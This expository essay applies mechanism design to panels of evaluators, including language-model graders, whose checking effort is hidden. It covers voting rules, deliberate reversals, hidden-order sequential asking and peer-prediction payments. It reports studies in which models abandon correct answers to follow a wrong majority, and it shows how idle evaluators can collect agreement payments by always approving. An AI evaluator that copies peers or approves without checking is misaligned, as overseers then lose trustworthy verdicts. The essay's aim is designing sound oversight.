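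This theorem also excludes an exactly even prior with equal harms, so it doesn't directly answer the objection. But the plain majority of seven is an imperfect rule by Gerardi and Yariv's definition, because it counts idle members' coin tosses as votes. A principal who made the best use of the members' information would ignore those tosses. If idle members abstained and all seven behaved alike, each would check only about 48% of the time, and the panel would be right 77.0% of the time.

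Counting the guesses preserves the incentive to check because it keeps the number of other votes even. If one of the other six members abstains, the remaining five cannot tie, so a sixth signal can't improve the decision. If that member votes at random instead, the six votes can tie, and the seventh member's vote may decide the result. In the very large panels discussed earlier, discarding idle votes raised accuracy, so a principal has to consider panel size before discarding them.

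A plain majority of seven also has a worse equilibrium, in which six members always check, the seventh always guesses, and the panel is right 83.7% of the time. Checking is worthwhile for each of the six, who gain 0.044 by it, but not for the seventh, who would gain only 0.0370. If the principal reverses slightly more than 5.9% of the 4–3 votes, checking becomes worthwhile for the seventh member.

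Reversals are more useful when members are more accurate. The table compares three designs for members with an accuracy of 0.9. Under the plain majority, all three members check with the same probability. In the last design, the principal reverses just enough 2–1 votes to make all three check every time.

| Cost of a check | One member | Three, plain majority | Three, some 2–1 votes reversed | Share of 2–1 votes reversed |
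|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 90.0% | 96.5% | 96.3% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 90.0% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 15% |
| 0.12 | 90.0% | 91.1% | 91.6% | 26% |
| 0.13 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 90.4% | 32% |

The plain majority does slightly better than the panel with reversals when checking takes less effort, and worse when it takes more. At an effort cost of 0.13, a plain majority of three does worse than one member alone, while the panel with reversals still does slightly better than one member. The differences are small, and a principal would need to know the accuracy and the effort cost quite precisely to benefit from them.

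### When everyone can see the effort

An imperfect rule can help even when effort is not hidden. *A Theory of Conservatism* (Li, 2001) studies a group that gathers too little evidence because its members free-ride. The group can reduce this problem by committing to a "conservative" rule, which requires strong evidence for the decision that the group's prior or preferences favour. For example, if most software changes are sound, the group would refuse to approve a change when the evidence for it is only weakly favourable, even though approval would probably be right. Members then have more reason to look for better evidence.

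Gerardi and Yariv explain that Li's committee has a fixed size, and that everyone can see how much each member invests and what that member finds. In Li's model, the distortion always makes the initially favoured decision harder to reach. In Gerardi and Yariv's own model, the direction of the distortion depends on whether members are more tempted to say "sound" or "faulty" without checking.

They also show that a principal who can see who checked, and who has enough members, does not need to distort the rule. It can promise to make the best decision if everybody checks and to decide against the evidence if anybody doesn't. In a panel of seven, one idle member would cut the chance of a right decision from 87.4% to 16.3%. Everyone checks, so the principal never has to carry out the threat. This is another reason to make effort visible, provided the members believe the threat.

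### Keeping a promise to ignore the majority

All these schemes depend on members believing that the principal will sometimes overrule the majority. Once seven members have checked and voted 4–3, the majority is right with probability 0.7. The members have already done their checking, so the principal gains nothing by overruling them. But if they expect the principal to follow the majority, the seventh member has no reason to check. Contreary (2011), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Information Acquisition*, a set of slides for a reading group at the London School of Economics, notes that committing to such decisions is "problematic". Other economists have therefore looked for the best design among those that always follow the evidence.

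A principal that uses software may find the promise easier to keep. It could publish the rule in advance and have a program draw a random number after the votes arrive and carry out the decision without human approval. The promise would be credible only if the principal couldn't easily get around this procedure. A company that can rerun the panel, ask one more reviewer or override the program will be tempted to do so whenever the lottery goes against the evidence, and well-informed evaluators would expect that.

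When a language model is being trained, the trainer can write the rule into the program that calculates the reward. If the reward depends on the panel's decision, including the occasional reversal, the model learns from the rule's consequences, so the rule's effect doesn't depend on a credible promise. But the effect may be hard to learn, because in the panel of seven the principal reverses fewer than 2% of all decisions, and the resulting change in the gain from checking is tiny compared with the randomness in each reward.

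A deliberate mistake is also hard to defend to the people it affects. If a hospital released a faulty update after four of seven reviewers had rejected it, the hospital could hardly justify the decision by saying that it kept the reviewers alert. The principal can avoid this problem by using a smaller panel or choosing its members differently.

### Choosing members who disagree with the principal

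So far, every member has weighed the two possible mistakes as the principal does. In *Costly Expertise* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007), the principal chooses up to two experts with different preferences. A project is equally likely to be great or inferior, and the principal would rather miss a great project than continue an inferior one. Each expert chooses how accurate a signal to acquire, and more accuracy takes more effort. Everyone can see the experts' findings but not their effort. The principal can't commit to a rule, so it makes whichever decision it prefers once the findings are in.

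If the principal is not too cautious, it does best to hire two experts with the opposite bias to its own, in an extreme form. These experts care only about missing a great project and don't mind continuing an inferior one. The principal does best to consult the second expert only if the first one's finding is favourable. If the principal is very cautious, no experts can change its mind, so it does best to hire nobody and abandon the project.

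The case where both experts work at the same time shows why the opposite bias helps. The principal continues the project only if both findings are favourable, so one expert's finding matters only when the other's is favourable. The other's finding is more likely to be favourable when the project is great, so an expert who cares about great projects has more at stake when its own finding can change the decision.

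Suppose an expert puts weight *q* on continuing an inferior project and 1 − *q* on missing a great one, and the other expert's accuracy is *a*. By the paper's formula, a small increase in the first expert's accuracy is worth ½ × [(1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × (1 − *a*)] per unit. With *a* = 0.7, this is 0.35 for an expert who cares only about missing great projects, 0.25 for one who weighs both mistakes equally, and 0.15 for one who cares only about continuing inferior projects.

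In a software review, a cautious company would choose two reviewers who hate to see good changes blocked, then require favourable findings from both. This makes sense only if the company can see the findings, such as the output of a test. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding the rejection of good changes, and whose verdict nobody can verify, would call every change good. The result therefore suits evaluators who must submit evidence that the principal can inspect, even if the principal can't tell how hard they searched.

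Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, also favours a mixed committee. Under any given voting rule, a more polarised committee acquires more information. If the designer can choose both the members and the rule, the best committee decides by unanimity. One decisive voter has a moderate bias towards one decision, and all the others are strongly biased the other way and provide information. In Persico's setting, by contrast, the members are identical, and unanimity can be best only if they are accurate enough.

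### When an interested party supplies the evidence

A panel may be able to get some of its evidence from whoever is seeking its approval. The developer of a software change, for example, wants the panel to approve it and can often test it with less effort than any reviewer. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) models a committee and a lobbyist who always wants approval. The lobbyist first chooses a test and publishes the result. Each member can then make an effort to gather more information privately before voting.

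The best rule in this model is to let the most demanding member decide alone. This is the member who would need to be most certain that the policy is good before approving it without further investigation. No other voting rule leads to fewer rejections of good policies, fewer approvals of bad ones or less checking effort for any member.

Suppose half of all changes are sound, and the most demanding reviewer will approve a change without checking once they are 90% sure it is sound. The developer's best test passes every sound change and one faulty change in nine. A change that passes is then 90% likely to be sound, so the reviewer approves it, and a change that fails is certainly faulty. If a reviewer with a threshold of 80% decided instead, the developer could use an easier test that passed one faulty change in four.

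No reviewer checks anything in this outcome, but the developer still supplies enough evidence because the reviewer would otherwise investigate. A more complicated vote can't do better. At 90% certainty, no other member would find it worthwhile to investigate either, at least if it expected its colleagues not to, so the developer could offer any panel the same test and win approval just as often. The test already passes every sound change, so any additional approvals would be of faulty ones.

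The result depends on strong assumptions. Akkar assumes that the developer can design any test at no cost and must publish the outcome even if it is unfavourable, whereas a real developer might run ten tests and report one. Akkar also assumes that the players settle on the equilibrium the lobbyist likes best. In other equilibria, members might investigate because they expect their colleagues to.

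Akkar gives an example of what can go wrong when the lobbyist has only two tests to choose from. If the more demanding of two members decides, the committee approves 80% of good policies and blocks 80% of bad ones. If the less demanding member decides, it approves every good policy but blocks only a third of the bad ones. The better choice depends on whether blocking good policies or approving bad ones does more harm.

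## Should evaluators be asked one at a time, and what should each one see?

A principal who asks evaluators one at a time can stop as soon as the answer is clear enough. This reduces the number of checks, and it can also make shared-goal evaluators more willing to check, because they can infer from being asked that the decision is still open. The benefit depends on what each evaluator sees. One that learns its place in the order, or reads the earlier verdicts, may have little reason to check. Language models that see other models' answers also tend to adopt them, even when those answers are wrong.

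### Asking in a hidden order

Gershkov and Szentes work out the best way to ask in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* (2009). The members in their model share a goal, each can pay for one private signal, and the principal counts their effort as a cost. They first prove that no design does better than a suitable sequence. They then look for the best sequence that always follows the evidence, so that the principal never has to promise to overrule a majority. It works as follows:

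1. The principal picks a member at random and asks it to check and report.
2. The member learns neither its place in the order nor what anyone else reported.
3. The principal works out the lead, which is the number of reports on one side minus the number on the other. If the lead reaches a threshold, the principal follows the majority. If not, it asks another member.
4. The threshold falls as reports accumulate, by at most one per report, until a lead of one is enough. At one or two points, the rule may leave it to chance whether to stop.

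Asking evaluators one at a time avoids checks that can't change the result. Contreary gives an example with nine available people, an accuracy of two-thirds and a cost of 0.04 per check. The best panel that votes all at once has five members, and if the first three findings agree, the other two checks are wasted.

The random order and the secrecy strengthen the incentive to check. Early reports rarely determine the outcome, while late ones often do. A member who can't tell whether it is early or late has to behave the same way in both cases, so the strong incentive to check when it is late makes up for the weak one when it is early.

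The falling threshold also gives members a reason to check. If the supply of members were unlimited and everyone checked when told to, the best threshold would stay constant. But when effort is hidden, a member has a reason to check only if the principal sometimes acts on a narrow lead. Such decisions are riskier, so the principal wants them to be rare but wants members to think them likely. This is possible because long sequences involve more members than short ones, so a member who receives a request should think a long sequence more likely than it is overall. The principal therefore accepts narrow leads mainly after many reports, when each risky decision motivates the most people.

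The result assumes that the two answers are about equally likely, that signals are independent and equally accurate, and that checks take no time. The principal must also keep to its stopping rule, even when the lead is smaller than it would like and it is tempted to ask for another report. If signals are weak enough, a design that always follows the evidence does as well as any other. If checks take little enough effort, the best design sometimes decides against the evidence, as in Gerardi and Yariv's panels.

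Asking evaluators in a hidden sequence can also work when they don't share the principal's goal. *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025) studies agents who each recommend an action and hope the principal will hire them to carry it out. The principal again does best by approaching them one at a time, revealing nothing about earlier recommendations, and hiring as soon as possible.

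### The running example in sequence

The simplest stopping rule is to stop once the majority is settled, meaning that the remaining members could not overturn it. The decision is then the same as if everyone had voted. If five members all check, the vote ends after:

- three reports with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.370
- four reports with probability 3 × (0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.3³ × 0.7) = 0.365
- five reports with probability 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.265

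The average is 3.9 checks instead of five, and the panel is still right 83.7% of the time.

With seven members and a cost of 0.04, the sequence also changes who is willing to check. When the principal asks all seven at once, a member who expects the others to check gains only 0.037 and prefers to guess. In a hidden sequence, the calculation is different:

1. If everyone checks, the vote ends after four, five, six or seven reports with probabilities 0.248, 0.311, 0.256 and 0.185. The average is 5.38 reports, so each member receives a request 5.38/7, or 76.8%, of the time.
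2. A member's vote is pivotal when the other six would split 3–3, which has probability 0.185. Neither side can then reach four votes without this member, so the vote is always still open when its turn comes.
3. Given that a member has received a request, its vote is therefore pivotal with probability 0.185/0.768 = 0.241. Checking gains it 0.2 × 0.241 = 0.048.

This exceeds the cost, so every member who is asked checks. The panel is right 87.4% of the time, with 5.4 checks on average. When the same seven members vote at once, the panel is right 85.5% of the time, with 6.5 checks. Reversing some 4–3 votes was useful only up to a cost of 0.0378. Asking the members in sequence keeps all seven willing to check up to a cost of 0.048, without ever overruling the majority.

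The improvement disappears for a member who knows that it is first. A majority of seven needs at least four reports, so the first four members are always asked and learn nothing from being asked. Each would gain 0.037 from checking, which is less than the cost, so none of them checks. The fifth member would gain 0.049, the sixth 0.084 and the seventh 0.2. When the order is hidden, each member's incentive to check is an average of these gains.

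Some evaluators, including some language models, may fail to make the inference from being asked. But the principal can state in the prompt that it sends requests only while a vote is open.

### Stopping sooner and asking more members

Waiting for a settled majority of seven is already a falling threshold, since it requires a lead of four after four reports, three after five, two after six and one after seven. A lower threshold at the start saves more checks. Gershkov and Szentes's condition for checking, as Contreary sets it out, makes it possible to compare such rules:

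1. For each point where the vote can stop, with a lead of *d* after *l* reports, take the probability of stopping there with the right decision.
2. Multiply it by *d* − (2*p* − 1)*l*, and add up the results.
3. Multiply the total by (2*p* − 1)/(4*p*(1 − *p*)), and divide by the average number of reports.

The result is a member's gain from checking when it receives a request. The table applies this to the running example. In the last three rows, the principal stops at a lead of three or when the majority is settled, whichever comes first.

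| Most members asked | Stopping rule | Average checks | Gain from checking | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Majority settled | 5.4 | 0.048 | 87.4% |
| 7 | Lead of three | 4.8 | 0.054 | 87.0% |
| 9 | Lead of three | 5.4 | 0.046 | 89.1% |
| 11 | Lead of three | 5.8 | 0.041 | 90.4% |

When a check costs 0.04, asking members in sequence keeps everyone checking in panels of up to eleven, but with thirteen the gain from checking falls to 0.038, which is below the cost. Eleven members who vote at once at the same cost carry out 5.5 checks on average, almost as many as the sequence, but are right only 75.5% of the time. The sequence does better because it spends more checks on items where the early reports disagree, and because its careful votes are not mixed with random ones.

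### When a sequence stops working

The most obvious drawback of asking evaluators one at a time is delay. If each review takes 20 minutes, the average Anthropic gives for its own service, seven reviewers working at once finish in 20 minutes. Asking them in sequence and stopping when the majority is settled takes 108 minutes on average. The principal always needs at least four reports, so it can ask the first four reviewers at once and any others one at a time. This reduces the average to about 48 minutes, with the same number of checks and the same decisions.

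Time can also reveal a member's position, and Contreary notes that it is doubtful whether members can remain ignorant of it once checks take time. Copies of a language model start without memory of each other's work, so a principal can send them identical prompts. But a copy may still infer from a timestamp, a numbered request or a test result from an earlier reviewer that it is not the first. A contractor who supplies several copies can count the requests.

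Another reason early stopping suits copies of one model poorly is that they tend to make the same mistakes. In the running example, a vote that stops at 4–0 is right 96.7% of the time if the members' signals are independent, but only 77.3% of the time if the members share one signal on 40% of items. Members who share a mistake agree quickly, so the principal stops soonest on some of the items that most need another kind of check.

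Leaked verdicts weaken a member's incentive to check most when they agree. Suppose the fourth of seven members learns that the first three all said "sound". It can end the vote by agreeing. If it checks and finds a fault, its report changes the decision only if the last three members also say "faulty". Given three approvals, the item is sound with probability 0.927, so checking gains 0.073 × 0.7⁴ − 0.927 × 0.3⁴, or 0.010. If checking takes effort worth 0.04, more than it gains, the member agrees without checking.

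Some sequential votes work even when everyone can see the earlier votes. Bognar, Börgers and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2015), in *An optimal voting procedure when voting is costly*, study voters who already know which candidate they prefer but must make an effort to vote. The best procedure again requires a lead that shrinks over time. It works with visible votes because abstaining counts as a vote for a default candidate, so only voters who oppose the default have to make an effort, and they do so for their own benefit. The proof requires voters to be about equally likely to prefer either candidate. A panel of evaluators can't use this method, because their effort goes into checking, which benefits everyone. Bognar and colleagues also consider it an advantage that votes are visible, since hiding them can be difficult in practice.

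### Models that adopt a wrong majority's answer

An evaluator may be less useful after seeing what others said, even if it has no reason to save effort. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with factual questions that require an unstated middle step. For example, to name the country where a person was born, a model may first have to recall the city. Each of four models first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, and a moderator asked the model to answer again. The test included only questions the model had answered correctly alone, between 476 and 668 for each model.

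One further version replaced the model's first answer in the transcript with a note that it had submitted an answer, and another removed that turn. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the peers' wrong answer.

| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden | First answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 89 | 62 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 73 | 77 |
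| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 71 | 60 |

The last column comes closest to an evaluator who reads three earlier verdicts before giving its own. Between 43% and 77% of the time, the models gave a wrong answer to a question they could answer correctly alone. Seeing their own first answer made three of the models less likely to follow their peers but made Llama more likely to. A single peer rarely changed a model's answer when the first answer was visible, and adding peers did not always increase their influence. Gemma followed three peers 25% of the time but five peers only 8% of the time.

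Ni and Zou also used the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is ready to produce. With the first answer hidden, models that gave in still had the correct middle step among their 100 leading candidates 25 to 43 percentage points more often than an unrelated name. This doesn't prove that they still believed their original answer, but in the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the middle step sometimes brought that answer back, which suggests that some of the agreement was superficial.

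A principal can't easily recover the lost votes by reading them from the model's internals. When three copies of each model debated freely, the most common stated answer after one round was at least as accurate as the most common internal one for all four models. Collecting every verdict before any evaluator sees another is simpler. The study used fairly small models and scripted peers, but the earlier false-consensus experiment found similar behaviour in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

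Real discussion has more mixed effects, because the others may be right. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with thousands of conversations among three language models. The human and model groups both worked on versions of a logic puzzle in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Discussion raised the average score in almost every type of group. But when exactly one model started with the right answer, the group's final average was below that model's first score in 46% to 51% of runs. Even when all three started with the right answer, the group ended up worse in 35% of runs.

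When only one member had the right answer, human groups lost it at least as often as the models did. But the models followed majorities more, brought up fewer of the cards that only one member had chosen, and settled on an answer sooner. Revealing everyone's first answer at the start of the discussion helped the models a little. So did telling them how close to correct each member currently was, which a real principal could not do. Models with wrong answers made more urgent requests to speak than those with right ones, so a principal shouldn't treat eagerness as a sign of accuracy. These models had at most 32 billion parameters. A group of GPT-5 copies scored 98.3% on the puzzle, which left little room to study how discussion goes wrong.

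### The same evidence or different evidence?

So far, every member has examined the same item, but a principal can also give each member a different part of it. Suppose half of all software changes contain one fault, which is equally likely to be in any of three files. A reviewer who reads the faulty file finds the fault 80% of the time, and reviewers never raise false alarms. One objection is enough to reject the change.

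If three reviewers each read a different file, each is the only one who can catch a fault in that file. Reading it raises the chance of a right decision by 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.133. If all three are responsible for every file and two of them read everything, the third catches only faults that both of the others missed. Reading all three files then raises that chance by 1/2 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.016. Dividing the files makes the decision depend much more on each reviewer's work, so it should discourage free-riding.

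Giving every reviewer all the files still has advantages if the reviewers read them. Three reviewers who read everything and miss different faults reach the right decision 99.6% of the time, compared with 90% when they divide the files. If they all miss the same faults, they do three times as much reading and are still right only 90% of the time. Having everyone read everything is therefore most useful when the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and those of language models often aren't.

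Dividing the evidence also requires the right way to combine the reports. Under majority voting, this panel would approve every faulty change, because only one of the three reviewers can see the fault. Letting one objection block the change solves this when a single file reveals the fault. If finding the fault takes facts from several files, the reviewers have to share what they know.

Language models have been poor at pooling information that is divided among them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested 15 models on 65 tasks in which the facts given to every model favour a wrong choice. In one task, four models choose where to go in an emergency. One is told that the river is just below the bridge, and another is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. Either fact alone seems harmless,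 but together they rule out the bridge. The models aren't told that their information differs.

After discussion, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. The best group, of Gemini 2.5 Pro copies, reached 67.1%. Larger groups did worse. With GPT-4.1, accuracy was 51.4% for groups of three and 2.3% for groups of seven, but the tasks differed between group sizes, and there were only five tasks for groups of seven.

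The models' main difficulty was bringing up what they knew. The researchers compared several remedies on 18 of the tasks:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One more model summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of structured exchange, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every member's facts revealed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

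In the structured exchange, each member shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each member summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain. Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information was less effective, raising accuracy to 46.7% on three tasks. Adding a designated dissenter to a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on these tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

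Newer models may pool facts better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier. The tasks also gave the models their evidence, so they didn't have to work to get it. When effort is hidden, a reviewer with nothing to report may have found no problems in its file, or may never have opened the file. If the evidence is divided among reviewers, no one else has that file and might notice that it was skipped.

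### When does similar information help?

Evaluators who see similar evidence can better predict each other's verdicts, which can make them either more or less willing to act. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024) shows that the effect depends on how many votes a decision needs. In the paper's example, a central bank's committee considers an unpopular interest rate rise. Members get their information without effort, but voting for the rise exposes them to public hostility. A member who believes the rise is justified will vote for it only if that vote is likely enough to decide the outcome.

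Suppose the committee has three members, the rise is justified, and each member's signal favours it with probability 0.7. Members vote for the rise whenever their signal favours it. The table shows how often a member whose signal favours the rise casts the pivotal vote, both when signals are fully separate and when all members receive the same signal 40% of the time.

| Votes needed | Separate signals | Same signal 40% of the time |
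|---|---|---|
| One | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Two | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.49 | 0.69 |

If the rise needs all three votes, a member's vote matters only when the other two favour it, and similar information makes that more likely. If one vote is enough, a member's vote matters only when the other two oppose the rise, and similar information makes that less likely. Basak and colleagues prove that both results hold for committees of any size above two. For voting rules between these extremes, the effect depends on exactly how the information becomes more similar.

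The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who has found a fault but will annoy the developer by objecting. Reviewers have more reason to speak up when their information is varied if one objection blocks the change, but when it is similar if all of them must object to block it.

Their model attaches the cost to voting rather than to gathering information, but similar information can also weaken the incentive to check. In the running example's majority panel of three, the third member gains 0.084 by checking if all signals are separate. If everyone who checks receives the same signal on 40% of items, the other two members always agree on those items, so the third check changes nothing there and the gain falls to 0.6 × 0.084, or 0.050.

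## Can evaluators be rewarded for checking when nobody knows the right answer?

Panel size, voting rules and the order of asking influence members through their interest in the decision. Outcome-neutral evaluators have no such interest, so the principal has to reward them for what they report. When nobody knows the right answer, the principal can only compare reports with each other, which is called peer prediction. This can make checking more worthwhile than blind agreement, but only if members who don't check have no easy way to give matching answers that vary from item to item.

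### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two reviewers whenever their verdicts match. Suppose 10% of software changes are faulty and a careful reviewer is right 95% of the time. If two careful reviewers make errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Two idle reviewers who always say "fine" agree every time, so they earn more than the careful pair without doing any work.

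A reviewer who expects its partner to check may prefer to check too, if matches pay enough. A careful partner calls 86% of changes fine, so a reviewer who always says "fine" matches it 86% of the time, compared with 90.5% for one who checks. To make checking worthwhile, each match must therefore pay at least 22 times the cost of a check. At that rate, two reviewers who check would each earn about 19 times the cost of a check, after subtracting that cost, but two who always say "fine" without checking would each earn 22 times.

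Some organisations reward agreement anyway. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) describes how employers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk can give several workers the same task and pay only those whose answers match. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation tried having grant applicants review each other's proposals. It adjusted the ranking of each applicant's own proposal according to how closely their reviews matched the overall ranking.

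### Paying only for surprising agreement

The payment rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh subtracts the agreement that two members would reach without looking at the same item. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

1. Two members judge the same item. Their score is 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't.
2. The principal takes one other item that only the first member judged, and one that only the second judged. If the verdicts on these two unrelated items match, it subtracts 1.
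3. It multiplies the result by a payment scale.

Two members who always say "fine" match in both comparisons and score 0. Two who toss coins match half the time in each comparison, so they also score 0 on average. Careful members match more often on the shared item, because that is the only comparison in which they judge the same thing. If members judge many items, the principal can replace the single comparison in the second step with the agreement rate expected from how often each member says "faulty".

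The average score of two careful members follows from their accuracy *p* and the share of faulty items *π*:

- On the shared item, they match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals ½ + ½(2*p* − 1)².
- On an item chosen at random, each says "faulty" with probability *h* = *πp* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*). On separate items, they therefore match with probability *h*² + (1 − *h*)², or ½ + ½(2*h* − 1)².
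- Since 2*h* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*π* − 1), the difference is ½(2*p* − 1)² × [1 − (2*π* − 1)²], which simplifies to 2*π*(1 − *π*)(2*p* − 1)².

(The paper's final formula is half this, but the line it starts from gives the full amount.)

With 10% of changes faulty and an accuracy of 0.95, the average score is 0.905 − 0.759 = 0.146. An idle member whose answers are unrelated to the item scores 0 on average, whatever its partner does. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the scale is at least 1/0.146, or about 7, times the cost of a check. If only 1% of changes are faulty, the average score falls to 0.016 and the scale must be about 62 times the cost, because careful reviewers say "fine" nearly all the time and would agree almost as often by chance.

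At the minimum scale, a careful member's average payment just covers its costs, but a single payment can be as low as minus 7 times the cost of a check, or minus 62 times when faults are rare. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score so that nobody owes money. With 10% of changes faulty, the principal would then pay about 8 times the cost of each check, and an idle member would still collect 7 times that cost. The scores are also noisy, so it takes about 50 comparisons on separate items before a careful member's average is likely to be clearly above zero (by two standard deviations), and about 2,900 if 1% of changes are faulty.

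Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for every member to work carefully and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays any member more. This holds even if members differ in ability or behave differently on different items. But it is also an equilibrium for every member to be idle, because a member whose partner ignores the items can't score above 0 by checking. If the partner checks a random half of the items, the gain from checking halves, so the scale has to double. Members also must not know who their partner is, or they could agree on answers in advance.

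### The cheapest contract

Azrieli asks how a principal can get a given level of accuracy for the least money. The experts in this model are outcome-neutral, and the principal can't fine them. Each gain in accuracy takes more effort than the last. Azrieli proves that the cheapest contract pays an expert only when all the experts give the same answer, because careful work raises the chance of a unanimous answer proportionally more than the chance of any other pattern of answers.

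Suppose that sound and faulty items are equally likely and that being right with probability ½ + *e* costs an expert *e*²/2. An accuracy of 0.7 then costs 0.02, and the marginal cost there is 0.2. With two experts at this accuracy, one expert's extra percentage point of accuracy raises the chance of a match by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so the bonus for a match must be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The experts match 58% of the time, and each earns 0.29 on average. The last column of the table shows what the principal would pay if it could reward each expert for being right.

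| | Two experts | Three | Five | Right answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bonus | 58% | 37% | 17% | 70% |
| Size of the bonus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Average pay per expert | 0.290 | 0.185 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

Paying three experts costs slightly less in total than paying two (0.555 compared with 0.58), because two colleagues who agree are a better standard of comparison than one. Each expert still earns several times the 0.02 that its effort costs. In a panel of two, an idle expert would match its careful colleague half the time and collect 0.25, so a careful expert has to earn more than that.

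The cheapest contract pays more for agreeing on the more common answer if the imbalance is small, but more for agreeing on the rare one if it is large. With 10% of items faulty, an accuracy of 0.95 and the same formula for costs, two experts would each receive a bonus of 1.33 when both say "faulty" and 0.45 when both say "fine". With 1% faulty, the bonuses are about 13 and 1. The larger bonus for "faulty" stops one expert from always saying "fine" while the other checks, but it doesn't stop both from always saying "fine". With 10% faulty, a careful expert keeps 0.39 after costs, while two who always say "fine" get 0.45 each and two who always say "faulty" get 1.33 each.

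Azrieli acknowledges that experts could match their reports without checking, but argues that this is hard if they can't communicate, especially when neither answer stands out. This argument is weak for software reviewers, because "fine" is the obvious answer when most changes are fine. It is even weaker for copies of one language model, as with the unanimity bonuses described earlier.

These contracts also work poorly when panel members examine different evidence. Azrieli shows that the cost rises as the experts' subjects become less related, and grows without limit as they approach independence. Suppose that in the example above, two experts study different parts of an item, and the parts are both sound or both faulty only 75% of the time. The bonus would then have to double to 1, and average pay would rise from 0.29 to 0.54.

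### Fining the minority

A principal that can fine members does not have to leave them so much profit. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies online courts such as Kleros, where anonymous jurors settle disputes by majority vote and are paid according to how many others voted the same way. The jurors do not care which side wins. Some are misinformed, so studying the case makes them more likely to be wrong, and no juror knows whether they are misinformed. But jurors can compare their opinions on past cases with the verdicts, and vote against their own opinion if the two usually differ.

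In one of the paper's examples, a well-informed juror who makes effort *x* is right with probability 1 − e^(−*x*)/2, so an accuracy of 0.7 takes an effort of 0.51. For a panel of three such jurors, the paper's conditions lead to the following payments:

1. Jurors study a case until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to their expected payment. At an accuracy of 0.7, a vote for the right answer must therefore be worth 1/0.3 = 3.33 more, on average, than a vote for the wrong one.
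2. If the others are also right 70% of the time, a juror who votes for the right answer is in the majority 91% of the time. One who votes for the wrong answer is in the majority 51% of the time.
3. The majority must therefore receive 3.33/0.4 = 8.3 more than the minority.

If the principal can't impose fines, it pays 8.3 to each juror in the majority, and a juror earns 6.6 on average. If it instead pays each majority juror 2.3 and fines each minority juror 6.1, the gap between majority and minority pay is about the same, but average pay falls to 0.51, which just covers the effort. For larger panels, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach use linear programming to find the cheapest payments, with a separate payment for each possible share of the votes.

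Fines don't remove the bad equilibria. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that under any payments of this kind, nobody making an effort is an equilibrium. If everyone else votes at random, neither answer is more likely to win, so studying the case earns a juror nothing. They also prove that every equilibrium has a mirror image, in which the jurors work just as hard but all vote the opposite way. Clear instructions might rule out the mirror image, but they would not make idle jurors work.

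### Paying only a large enough winning side

Sharing a fixed budget in proportion to effort gives Cardano's representatives a reason to work but no reason to vote according to what they find. Beccuti and Schneider add the condition that only the winning side shares the budget, and only if it contains more than half of the members. Voting weight depends on effort, so without the majority requirement a single member with 60% of the weight could win alone and keep the whole budget.

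In their example, three members share a budget of 1.2, each unit of effort costs 1 and both answers are equally likely:

| | Share by effort | Pay a large enough winning side |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per member | 0.267 | 0.317 |
| Each member's accuracy | 0.767 | 0.817 |
| Accuracy of the decision | 0.862 | 0.912 |
| Each member's pay minus cost | 0.133 | 0.083 |

The more accurate outcome is only one of several equilibria under the new rule, and the members would prefer a different one. They share the same budget either way, so as a group they get no extra reward for the extra effort. In another equilibrium, members make the original effort of 0.267 and vote honestly. In a third, they make that same effort to earn a larger share, but all vote to accept regardless of what they find, so the decision is right half the time.

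The rule doesn't solve the problem of hidden effort either, because it still bases payments on voting weights that reveal how hard each member worked. A principal who receives only verdicts from three contractors has no record of their effort. The rule also doesn't remove the limit that a fixed budget places on large panels whose members all work equally hard.

### A cheap cue that everyone can see

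Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee assumes that a member learns about an item only by checking it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this is rarely true. A student who glances at an essay can see its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes without reading the argument. Everyone sees these same features, even though they may reveal little about quality.

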